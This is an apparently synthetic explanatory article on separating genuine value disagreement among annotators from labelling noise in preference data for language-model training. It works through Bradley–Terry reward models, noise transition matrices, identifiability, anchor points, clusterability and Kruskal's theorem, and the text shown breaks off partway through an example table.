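# Telling genuine value disagreement from labeling noise in preference data

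## What a disagreement between annotators can mean

To collect preference data, developers of language models show annotators (people who label data) a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. They gather thousands of these choices and train their models towards the preferred responses. Annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two such datasets and found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Part of this disagreement is error, and part comes from people wanting different things.

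Suppose 100 annotators are asked whether a daughter may move her father, who has early dementia, into a care home against his stated wish. Answer A is that she may, because his safety comes first. Answer B is that she should respect his wish and accept the risk. Seventy annotators choose A and thirty B.

Some of the thirty may have made a slip, which is an answer they would withdraw on a careful second look. For example, they may have clicked the wrong button or misread a "not" at the end of a long session. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies survey researchers' theory of measurement error to annotation. It calls this within-person error, in which the same annotator gives different answers on different occasions because of tiredness or distraction.

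Others may have had no opinion and picked B because they had to choose something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call such answers non-attitudes, a term from public-opinion research. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave close to random answers. But someone with no settled answer may still care about the question. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference (should a runaway trolley spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag?) from conflict (should it spare a thousand people or your mother?). A person in conflict has strong values but no way to rank them, and a forced choice makes that person look either decisive or careless.

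An annotator could also vote for B because they read the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of instructions that ask for the more "helpful" answer, which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. An annotator looking for emotional support might choose B for its gentler tone while agreeing with A about the father.

Annotators can also disagree because one of them holds a settled but mistaken belief, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a label reflects a value. An annotator who wrongly thinks the law forbids the move will choose B today and again next month. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator without the medical knowledge who, on two separate occasions, marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures.

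Finally, some of the thirty may understand the question, know the facts, and care more about the father's freedom than about his safety. Their answer is a principled minority judgment, which means that it differs from the majority's and that the annotator holds it stably, for reasons, and with an understanding of the task and the facts.

When 70 annotators choose A and 30 choose B, the counts don't measure how many people favour each on reflection. Annotators who pick at random choose A about as often as B, and others can agree with the majority by mistake. The right remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. A developer can ask an annotator who slipped to judge again, let an undecided one abstain, rewrite ambiguous instructions and supply a missing fact. None of these remedies should change a principled minority judgment.

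### How votes become a reward

Most training on votes like these uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions and have annotators compare pairs of its responses. They fit a reward model to the comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x.

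Annotators supply votes and the reward model needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with a number for each competitor that he called its playing strength, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. It makes the probability of a vote depend only on the gap between two scores:

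$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here A ≻ B means that the annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, by maximising the average log probability that the formula gives to the chosen response across all comparisons. If the care-home question were the only item, the best fit would be a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Only the gap matters, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit exactly as well as 5.85 and 5. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, is based on the same likelihood (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

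A well-known derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula starts from how each annotator chooses. It assumes that every response has a utility that is the same for everyone. Each time someone compares two responses, an independent random term is added to each utility, and the person picks the response with the larger total. If the random terms follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. On this account, the thirty annotators who chose B did so because the random terms favoured B by more than 0.85. The formula has no term for the annotator, so under the model someone who chose B would still have a 70% chance of choosing A if asked again.

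The usual model, then, treats every departure from the common reward as chance. This was partly deliberate, because people are noisy and inconsistent and researchers wanted a model that allowed for this. But Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that the model treats much else as chance too. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity and values, lapses of rationality, and the particular instructions the annotator had. Flanigan and Si reach a similar result for indecision. They show that Bradley–Terry and closely related models are the special case of their own model in which being torn, or not caring, is reduced to noise between two decisive answers.

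A good fit does not establish that annotators disagree by chance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that comparison data encode, for each pair, the probability of preferring one response to the other. For a single pair, the model can match any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by adjusting the gap between the two scores. With three or more responses it can fail, for instance when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But even a perfect fit across thousands of responses would leave the cause of the disagreement open. Suppose the model's random terms are drawn once for each annotator and then stay fixed. They are now personal tastes, and no annotator ever wavers. If each annotator votes once, the pooled votes have exactly the same distribution as if the terms were drawn anew for every vote.

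### Noise, hidden variables and identifiability

A separate body of research, mostly on classification, starts from the idea that each item has a true label and asks how the label in the dataset came to differ from it. An item is the thing judged, here a prompt with two candidate responses, and label noise is any such difference between the true label and the one in the dataset. Researchers describe the noise with a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that a true label i appears in the data as label j. An invented example for comparisons:

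| True label | Data show A | Data show B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B is better | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Annotators who habitually click the left-hand response, which is always A, could produce errors this lopsided. If A is truly better in 600 of 1,000 items, the data will show A as preferred in about 540 of those 600 and, wrongly, in about 80 of the other 400, or about 620 in all.

Noise is class-dependent when one transition matrix holds for every item, so the chance of an error depends only on the item's true label. This assumption is convenient but often false, because some items are harder to label than others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) repeats the stock example that a blurry X-ray is misdiagnosed more often than a sharp one. Similarly, two fluent answers that differ in one easily missed fact are harder to compare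 than an essay and gibberish. Noise is instance-dependent when the transition matrix varies from item to item.

The true label in these models is a hidden variable, which means it is unobserved but shapes the observed labels. An annotator's viewpoint, a stable way of judging that some annotators share, can be another. Hidden variables are usually tractable because the model assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the hidden variable is known, the labels carry no further information about each other. If two annotators judge the same item, each with the error rates in the table, the chance that the second will say A is 62% before anyone votes. If the first says A, it rises to 81%, because the first vote is evidence about the true label. But if we already know that A is truly better, the chance is 90% whatever the first annotator said. The assumption fails when both annotators believe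 the same plausible falsehood, or when they share a viewpoint that the model leaves out.

Suppose a researcher has only the 1,000 labels, one per item, and 620 of them are A. These labels are consistent with the table above, where A is truly better in 600 items. They are also consistent with no errors and A better in 620 items, or with 10% errors in both directions and A better in 650. A million more labels would make the 62% estimate more precise but would not favour any of the three explanations. A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data of that kind would reveal it. The error rate in this example is not identifiable. Real items also have features, such as their text, but *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that noise rates remain non-identifiable even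 with these features unless one makes assumptions about the structure of the problem.

Having too little data is a much milder problem than being unable to tell what a disagreement consists of, because more votes fix it. If 70 of 100 votes favor A, the usual 95% interval for A's share in the wider population runs from about 61% to 79%. With 10,000 votes in the same proportion, it runs from about 69% to 71%, but we still don't know what the 30% consists of. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an evenly split anonymous vote fits a population of identical coin-flippers, two stable camps, or people with no preference at all. To distinguish between these, a researcher needs a different kind of data or a well-supported assumption. Not every failure of identification is harmful. The absolute level of a Bradley–Terry score is also unidentifiable, but this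 doesn't matter because only the gaps between scores affect training.

### Two ways to go wrong

A developer who mistakes the thirty dissenters for noise erases a minority's values. This often happens before training, when the developer keeps only the majority label, recording the item as a plain win for A. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such labels and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly on divided items as on items where annotators agreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix this. In work on hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that three models agreed with the majority on roughly 70% of the posts that annotators had disagreed about.

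Even when the reward gap accurately reflects the split between annotators, tuning a language model on that reward can suppress the minority's preferred response. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi give the optimal policy, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 0.85. With β at 1, the tuned model gives A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, matching the annotators. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1. With no penalty, the model always answers A, which is called preference collapse.

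The opposite mistake is to train on errors as if they were values. In experiments on two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators whose own answers were most inconsistent. This flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so these annotators had a lot of influence. The labels are not necessarily better without them, since an annotator may waver on hard questions and still have values worth counting.

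Older crowdsourcing work tends to treat disagreement between annotators as error. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) assumed a true but unavailable response for each patient in a set of medical records and estimated how often each observer was wrong. Recent work tends to treat disagreement as signal, because some items have several plausible answers and some judgments are subjective. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls such disagreement human label variation. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works by Xu and Jurgens (2026), traces the field's move from the older view to the newer one.

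Neither view is safe to apply to every case. Kraus and Kroll (2025) mostly hold the newer view, but in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* they object to colleagues who would keep every label in a subjective task, since people get tired and misread instructions there too. Chew and colleagues include both possibilities in one model. Each annotator has a personal true answer to each item, which combines an interpretation everyone shares with the annotator's own stable departure from it. The recorded label depends on that personal answer, the ambiguity of the item, the annotator's general habits and momentary noise. If the stable departures are zero, the model reduces to the older view, with one truth per item. If they are large, the care-home question has no single "true label", so a transition matrix for it would have no true label to start from.

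## What can be learned from one label per item

Many preference datasets hold a single vote on each item. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, use a small counterexample to show why such data cannot explain their own dissent. Let p be the probability that an item's true label is A, e_A the chance that a true A appears in the data as B, and e_B the chance that a true B appears as A. Then

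$$P(\text{data show A}) = p\,(1-e_A) + (1-p)\,e_B$$

Suppose the true label is certainly A and both error rates are 30%. The formula gives 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.70. Now suppose the true label is A with probability 0.7, and the error rates are 10% when the true label is A and 23.3% when it is B. The formula again gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70.

For a photograph, "A with probability 0.7" might mean that the picture is too blurred to tell. For the care-home question, it can mean that 70% of annotators would choose A on reflection and 30% would choose B. Under this second reading, the counterexample is the same as the puzzle of the thirty dissenters. If everyone favours A, all thirty B votes are slips. In the case where people disagree, about seven of the thirty come from people who favour A and slipped, and the other 23 come from people who favour B. The vote split gives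 one equation with three unknowns: the share of people who favour A and the slip rate in each group.

The counterexample also makes the problem easier than it is in practice, because it assumes the researcher knows the exact figure of 0.70 for this item. With one vote per item, a model has to estimate that figure by pooling similar items. To get further, a researcher must assume something about how items resemble each other, and several such assumptions make the transition matrix identifiable.

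### Anchor points and irreducibility

An anchor point is an item whose true label is certain. There p equals 1, so the formula reduces to 1 − e_A and the share of B labels equals the error rate, e_A. A comparison between a correct answer and gibberish is a good candidate. If 10% of the votes on such comparisons go to the gibberish, e_A is 10%. If the noise is class-dependent, the same rate applies to the rest of the dataset.

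The general version of this argument is a statistical problem called mixture proportion estimation. A researcher observes two distributions, F and H, and knows that F is a blend of H and some unseen distribution J:

$$F = (1-\kappa)\,J + \kappa H$$

The task is to find κ. Liu, Cheng and Zhang show that class-dependent noise with two labels can be treated as two such problems. Let F be the distribution of items marked B, H the distribution of items marked A, and J the distribution of items that are truly B. Mislabelling makes F partly resemble H.

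Of the 1,000 items from before, 600 are truly A, and the error rates are 10% and 20%, so 620 are marked A and 380 are marked B. Suppose that 100 of the items are gibberish comparisons, all truly A. About 90 of them are marked A and 10 are marked B. Because none of them are truly B, the 10 marked B can only have come from the H part of the blend. They make up 2.6% of the items marked B, while the 90 make up 14.5% of the items marked A. Dividing 2.6% by 14.5% gives κ ≈ 0.18. The same calculation with items that are certainly B gives a second proportion, and the two proportions determine both error rates.

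Irreducibility, a weaker condition that still suffices, requires that J not contain a share of H. For any kind of item S, F(S) is at least κH(S), so F(S)/H(S) is an upper bound on κ. If irreducibility holds, some kinds of items bring this bound as close to κ as desired, and an anchor point makes it equal to κ.

Usually nobody knows in advance which items are anchor points, so the standard method trains a model on the noisy labels and picks the items on which it is most confident. The estimate therefore depends on the model's accuracy. *Beyond Images* (2022) notes that the condition is hard to satisfy when items have lower-quality features, which is common outside image data. Newer methods keep the main restriction, that noise is class-dependent. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes this, and also that each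 label is more likely to be recorded when it is true than when any other label is true.

A contested value question cannot be an anchor point, because some people would choose each answer even after reflection. A developer can measure the slip rate on gibberish comparisons planted elsewhere in the dataset, but that rate may not hold for a long, difficult question about dementia. The estimate of how many annotators favour each answer depends heavily on the slip rate. If annotators slip 5% of the time in both directions on the care-home question, a 70% vote for A implies that 72% of them favour A. The same vote implies 83% if the slip rate is 20%, and 100% if it is 30%.

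### Borrowing labels from neighbours

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) presents a method that doesn't need items whose true label is certain. It relies instead on an assumption called clusterability. A neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, its representation, and similar items get similar representations. A dataset satisfies clusterability if every item has the same true label as the two items whose representations are closest to its own. The method doesn't require knowing what that label is.

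The item and its two neighbours then supply three labels for one hidden truth. If errors are independent and all three items have the same transition matrix, the rates of agreement are

$$P(AA) = p(1-e_A)^2 + (1-p)e_B^2, \qquad P(AAA) = p(1-e_A)^3 + (1-p)e_B^3$$

These rates separate the three explanations of the 62% share of A labels that single labels leave open:

| Explanation | One label is A | Item and one neighbour both A | All three A |
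|---|---|---|---|
| 600 truly A, errors of 10% and 20% | 62% | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| 620 truly A, no errors | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 650 truly A, errors of 10% both ways | 62% | 53.0% | 47.4% |

Zhu, Song and Liu prove that the full set of agreement rates uniquely determines the transition matrix, provided the matrix is invertible and each true label is recorded correctly more often than as any other single label. Liu, Cheng and Zhang connect this to a theorem on hidden variables that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s.

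The evidence that real data are clusterable comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two image collections with 10 and 100 classes, each with 50,000 small training images. With a network trained on correct labels, at least 99.9% of images in both collections shared their class with their two nearest neighbours. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, the share was 89% for CIFAR-10 and 84% for CIFAR-100, and at 40% wrong it fell to 80% and 68%. The 99.9% figure is to be expected, because the researchers trained each network until it fitted its training labels almost perfectly, and a network that has learned the correct classes of these images will place them next to others of the same class. Someone who needs to estimate label noise has no network trained on correct labels, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

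Liu, Cheng and Zhang also give a theoretical reason to expect clusterability. In their model the dataset is so large that every item probably occurs at least three times, so its nearest neighbours are copies of it. The model then draws one true label for all three.

That last step fails for value judgments, because the three people who would label the three copies of the care-home question may want different things. Suppose no annotator makes a mistake and 70% prefer the safety-first response, which appears as A in half of the copies and as B in the other half. The estimator assumes that each trio has one true label, so it attributes all disagreement within a trio to error. Its unique solution is an error rate of 30% in both directions. Every condition of the theorem holds if "true label" means the majority's choice, but the method then counts every principled minority judgment as a mistake.

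### Features in place of extra labels

An item's features can also substitute for the missing labels. Liu, Cheng and Zhang consider a known group of items that share one transition matrix and have a single noisy label each. If there are K possible true labels, the matrix is identifiable when the items have at least K informative features that are conditionally independent given the true label. A feature is informative if no two true labels give it the same distribution. For a choice between A and B, two such features are enough. Other labels on the same item can be used in a similar way. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses the correlations between them to identify a class-dependent matrix.

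Features like this are hard to find for preferences. Suppose the features are the difference in length between two responses and the difference in how many sources they cite. These would have to be unrelated among items where A is truly better, but longer responses usually cite more sources whichever response is better. A deeper problem is that the method recovers whichever hidden variable makes the features independent of each other, and that could just as easily be the topic as which response is better.

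If the groups are unknown, the requirement rises to 2|G|K − 1 features, where |G| is the number of groups. Two groups and two labels need seven features instead of two, and five groups need nineteen. The features must also tell apart every combination of group and true label. Ignoring the groups has a cost, which Liu, Cheng and Zhang bound from below. If T₁ and T₂ are the true matrices of two groups and a researcher fits one matrix T* to both, then

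$$\lVert T_1 - T^*\rVert_F + \lVert T_2 - T^*\rVert_F \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert T_1 - T_2\rVert_F$$

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose annotators make errors 5% of the time on one group of items and 25% on the other. The matrices are then 0.4 apart, and the bound implies a total error of at least 0.28. The triangle inequality gives a stronger lower bound of 0.4, which a compromise error rate of 15% attains exactly.

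Even a correctly recovered matrix for a group may reflect differences in values rather than errors. Suppose two communities label separate groups of items, and 80% of the second community choose B where the first would choose A. The error rate in the second group's matrix would be 80%. That number may be accurate, but calling it an error rate assumes that the first community is right.

To test whether better features help, Liu, Cheng and Zhang estimated transition matrices for CIFAR-10 with features from three networks. One was trained on labels with 10% noise. The other two, SimCLR and IPIRM, were trained on images without labels, and IPIRM was also trained to make its features fully independent. The figures are the average error per matrix entry, in percentage points. In the asymmetric case, a wrong label is always the class that follows the true one in the list.

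| Features | Asymmetric, 30% | Asymmetric, 40% | Instance-dependent, 40% | Instance-dependent, 50% | Instance-dependent, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy labels | 14.51 | 15.20 | 8.39 | 6.91 | 6.18 |
| SimCLR | 4.42 | 4.41 | 2.91 | 2.55 | 2.64 |
| IPIRM | 3.73 | 3.74 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 2.37 |

With ten classes the worst possible score is 20, so the noisy-label features did very badly in the asymmetric cases. Even IPIRM's 3.73 means the estimate put about 19% of each row's probability in the wrong place. These 2022 results support the theory only indirectly. The researchers fed the features into the neighbour-based estimator of Zhu, Song and Liu, so the gains may come from better neighbours rather than from independent features.

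### Letting the matrix vary from item to item

In the methods described so far, a single matrix covers either the whole dataset or a group of items. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) let the matrix vary with every item but assume that similar items have similar matrices. They justify this assumption with psychological evidence that people tend to give similar-looking things the same label. During training, their method penalises differences between the matrices of neighbouring items that have the same recorded label.

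Smoothness alone cannot determine the matrix uniquely, even with unlimited data, although the researchers expect it to. Using a single matrix for all items is as smooth as possible, and several such matrices fit the 1,000 labels above equally well. Another part of the method does most to identify the matrix. It first extracts "confident clean examples" from the noisy data, then treats their inferred labels as correct.

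Statisticians call those inferred labels Bayes-optimal, meaning that each is the most probable label for its item. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) makes the substitution explicit by modelling the transition from the Bayes-optimal label to the recorded one. The substitution is convenient because the most probable label is never uncertain and is easier to infer from noisy data. That label is a sensible stand-in for the truth when the item is a blurred digit, but using it on the care-home question makes A the true answer by definition, so the thirty votes for B count as noise before any estimation is done.

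More recent theory relies on different assumptions. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits each item into a part that determines the true label and a part that contributes to errors, and proves that a causal version of the transition matrix is identifiable if the error-related part can be recovered. *MIND* (2026) assumes that the noise comes from a limited number of hidden error modes, each with its own matrix, and trains a network to learn regions of its representation space that serve as anchors for these modes. Both could suit preference data in which errors have a recognisable cause, such as length. But if an item's mention of family duty leads some annotators to choose B, that mention predicts departures from the majority just as well as length does, and single labels don't show which of the two causes errors and which reflects annotators'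 values.

### When noise does no harm

Sometimes a learner can do well without knowing the transition matrix. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, study instance-dependent noise through a quantity they call relative signal strength. With two labels, let η be the true probability of A for an item and η̃ the probability that the data show A. The strength is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta - 1/2}{\eta - 1/2},\; 0\right\}$$

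The strength is zero when noise has made the wrong label the majority. Suppose a fraction ε of items have a strength at or below some threshold κ (unrelated to the mixture proportion above). In the worst case, any method that learns only from the noisy labels has an error rate that exceeds the best possible classifier's by at least ε/2, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. A classifier that ignores the noise exceeds the best possible error rate by at most ε, plus a similar shrinking term, so no other method can do much better in general.

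On a version of CIFAR-10 in which 40% of the human labels were wrong, a linear classifier on top of features learned without labels reached 95.7% accuracy. The researchers estimate that noise had changed the most probable label for at most 4% of the images.

Both cases of the counterexample are harmless by this standard. The relative signal strength is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if everyone favours A and 0.2/0.2 = 1 if 70% do. A classifier trained on the raw votes correctly answers A in both, so it can ignore the noise without distinguishing the two cases. A reward model has to distinguish them because its scores also depend on the size of the majority. Under Bradley–Terry, a 70–30 split in the population implies a gap of 0.85 between the two scores, while unanimity implies an unbounded gap. The theorem guarantees the majority's answer but doesn't address the size of the minority.

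### Preference training that models flipped votes

Recent methods for training on preferences apply the same ideas to individual comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an annotator first forms a preference according to Bradley–Terry and that something external, such as a distraction, may then flip it. If p is the original probability of a vote and ε is the chance of a flip, the probability of seeing that vote in the data is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The paper's method, FA-DPO, predicts ε for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable they are under the language model, and the gap between their rewards. It alternates between training this predictor and training the language model.

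The same counterexample applies to FA-DPO. A 70% vote for A fits p = 1 with ε = 0.3, p = 0.8 with ε = 0.17, and p = 0.7 with no flips. In their two main theorems, Xu and colleagues prove that the flip predictor converges quickly to the right answer if the model already has the correct p, and that the method recovers the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are correct.

Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the training pairs in experiments with the UltraFeedback dataset and a small language model. FA-DPO then ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for ordinary direct preference optimization. However, they generated these artificial flips with a model of the same logistic form that FA-DPO fits, after removing pairs whose responses had similar scores. The result shows that FA-DPO can find flips that follow a pattern it is built to detect. In real data, annotators with a minority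 viewpoint may also cluster on long or difficult items, and FA-DPO's flip predictor would learn that pattern just as readily.

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that noisy feedback alone generally cannot identify error rates that vary by item, so they add a small set of clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. CleanRM predicts two error rates for each item and uses them to correct the training objective. If the rates are right, the corrected objective matches the clean one in expectation. CleanRM adjusts the predicted rates until the corrected data resemble the clean set, comparing items and labels jointly.

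The clean labels add information, but what they identify depends on who supplies them. One of the paper's examples compares a response that offers practical help with one that offers empathy. Pan and colleagues grant that neither criterion is universally dominant, but they suppose that the true preference is for practical help and treat the votes of annotators who value emotional support as noise. If the experts who write the clean labels share that priority, CleanRM will correct those votes more accurately than a method without clean labels could.

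### What noise filters throw away

Many developers skip the transition matrix and remove or flip suspicious labels. They often identify these labels by their loss, which measures how badly a label fits the model's prediction. Suppose a reward model has learned that A wins the care-home comparison 70% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 for a vote for A and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 for a vote for B. Any cut-off between these two values removes all thirty votes for B and none for A, so the model is then retrained on a unanimous vote.

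When a dataset records only the item and the vote, a mistaken vote for B and a principled vote for B produce identical rows. A filter that uses only those rows can't keep one and drop the other, whatever its threshold.

Some existing filters use reward models to decide which labels are wrong. *Clean First, Align Later*, a 2025 benchmark of cleaning methods, describes one that trains eight reward models on the dataset and averages how far each pair's chosen response outscores the rejected one. The method treats the 10% to 40% of pairs with the lowest averages as mislabelled, then deletes or flips them. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps pairs whose labels agree with two reward models and flips pairs whose labels do not. When people checked, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones.

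The 92% is good evidence that most flips corrected real errors, but a sizeable minority of the flipped pairs could still be contested. If human checkers split 70 to 30 on contested pairs and agreed completely on the rest, an average of 92% would mean that about 27% of the flipped pairs were contested.

Automatic estimates of the noise in a dataset need similar care. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the error-detection tool Cleanlab on five preference datasets. The tool flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.6% in HelpSteer, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Their training method, SelectiveRM, leaves out a preset fraction of examples whose labels conflict most with the labels of similar texts.

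Cleanlab checks labels against the predictions of a model trained on the same kind of labels. A model that had learned nothing about a two-way choice would disagree with about half of them, so a rate of 48% may reflect a weak model or a divided population as much as careless annotators. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, found that errors were frequent and systematic because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. The model learned the mistaken convention and was confident in the wrong labels. Such a filter can therefore miss errors that most annotators share and remove labels that reflect a minority's values.

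*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the best-known theoretical argument against discarding odd examples. It models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare, such as unusual bird species within the class "bird". In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations will appear only once. Some have a frequency of around 1/n, so learning their one example improves predictions on future cases. Others are so rare that learning their one example is useless. A learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it must memorise both to achieve near-optimal accuracy.

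Refusing to fit one-of-a-kind examples can greatly reduce accuracy. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The argument extends to noisy labels as long as the recorded label is still the most likely one. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, points out that the argument requires a low noise rate and that it is unclear how far it generalises to typical datasets.

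Filters meant to remove mislabeled examples can also remove valid ones. *Self-Filtering* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2022) observes that selecting low-loss examples discards valid ones near the boundary between classes, and proposes tracking how predictions fluctuate during training instead. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) finds that filters discard rare classes disproportionately, and that the imbalance grows as the model trains on its own selections. According to *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), methods for correcting noise are also more likely to fail on rare examples, which is worrying when those examples come from a historically disadvantaged group.

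Feldman's argument does not cover the thirty dissenters, because it assumes that every subpopulation has one correct label. The care-home question is also a common item, with seventy votes the other way. Feldman says that when a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from those and may do harm by memorising the wrong one. The argument applies to rare items, such as a question about a custom that only a small community knows. It also covers rare viewpoints on common items, but only if the data include whose viewpoint each label expresses, so that "this question, asked of this community" becomes its own subpopulation.

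Two methods show how much that extra record matters. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on training image generators, counts noisy labels as a kind of minority preference and corrects the influence of all such preferences towards the view of the general public. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) starts from comparisons labelled by a known minority and scores them with a reward model trained on everyone. It trains only on the pairs where the scores conflict with the labels, which make up between a third and a half of the data. A noise filter would delete these pairs first. The method can treat them as signal because the labels are known to come from a particular community, although it still cannot tell which of them are mistakes.

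## What several labels per item add

When two annotators label the same items, a researcher also learns how often they agree. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of how to estimate the error rates of medical tests when no test is definitive, shows that two labels per item are still too few to estimate all the unknowns. If R annotators each choose between A and B, the unknowns are two error rates per annotator and the share of items that are truly A, or 2R + 1 in total. The data are the frequencies of the 2^R possible voting patterns, which add up to 100%, so only 2^R − 1 of them are free to vary. With two annotators, there are five unknowns and only three free frequencies.

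| Annotators per item | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

If all annotators have the same error rates, there are only three unknowns. But it no longer matters who cast which vote, so n labels per item give only n free frequencies, and at least three labels are still needed.

Liu and colleagues give two explanations that cannot be told apart with only two labels per item. In the first, 70% of items are truly A, and annotators mislabel both kinds of item 20% of the time. In the second, 80% are truly A, and annotators mislabel about 24% of those and 7% of the rest.

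| Explanation | One label is A | Two labels both A | Three labels all A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% truly A, errors of 20% both ways | 62.0% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 80% truly A, errors of 24% and 7% | 62.0% | 46.0% | 34.8% |

To see why the third label helps, let t be the chance that an annotator picks A on a given item. It equals 1 − e_A if the item is truly A and e_B if it is truly B. Single labels give the average of t across items, which we can call m. Pairs give the average of t², and so the variance v. Triples give the average of t³, and so the skew s, meaning the average of (t − m)³. If the two values of t are m + u and m − w, then

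$$u - w = \frac{s}{v}, \qquad uw = v$$

In the first row of the table, m is 0.62, v is 0.46 − 0.62² = 0.0756 and s is −0.0181. So u − w is −0.24 and uw is 0.0756, which gives u = 0.18 and w = 0.42. Annotators therefore pick A 80% of the time on one kind of item and 20% on the other. The first kind makes up w/(u + w), or 70%, of the items.

The calculation divides by v, so it is undefined when v is zero. This happens if annotators answer the same way whichever label is true, or if every item has the same true label.

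### Kruskal's theorem

Kruskal's theorem extends this to any number of possible true labels. It concerns a hidden variable with K possible values, each with a positive probability, and n observations that are conditionally independent given that variable. For each observation i, a matrix M_i has one row per hidden value, listing the probabilities of the possible outcomes. If the rows are different enough, the distribution of the observations determines all the matrices and the share of each hidden value, except for the names of the values. The exact condition is

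$$\mathrm{Kr}(M_1) + \mathrm{Kr}(M_2) + \dots + \mathrm{Kr}(M_n) \;\ge\; 2K + n - 1$$

Kr stands for Kruskal rank. It is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Consider an invented matrix for annotators who may declare a tie but usually pick a side anyway:

| True state | Vote A | Vote B | Vote "tie" |
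|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B is better | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
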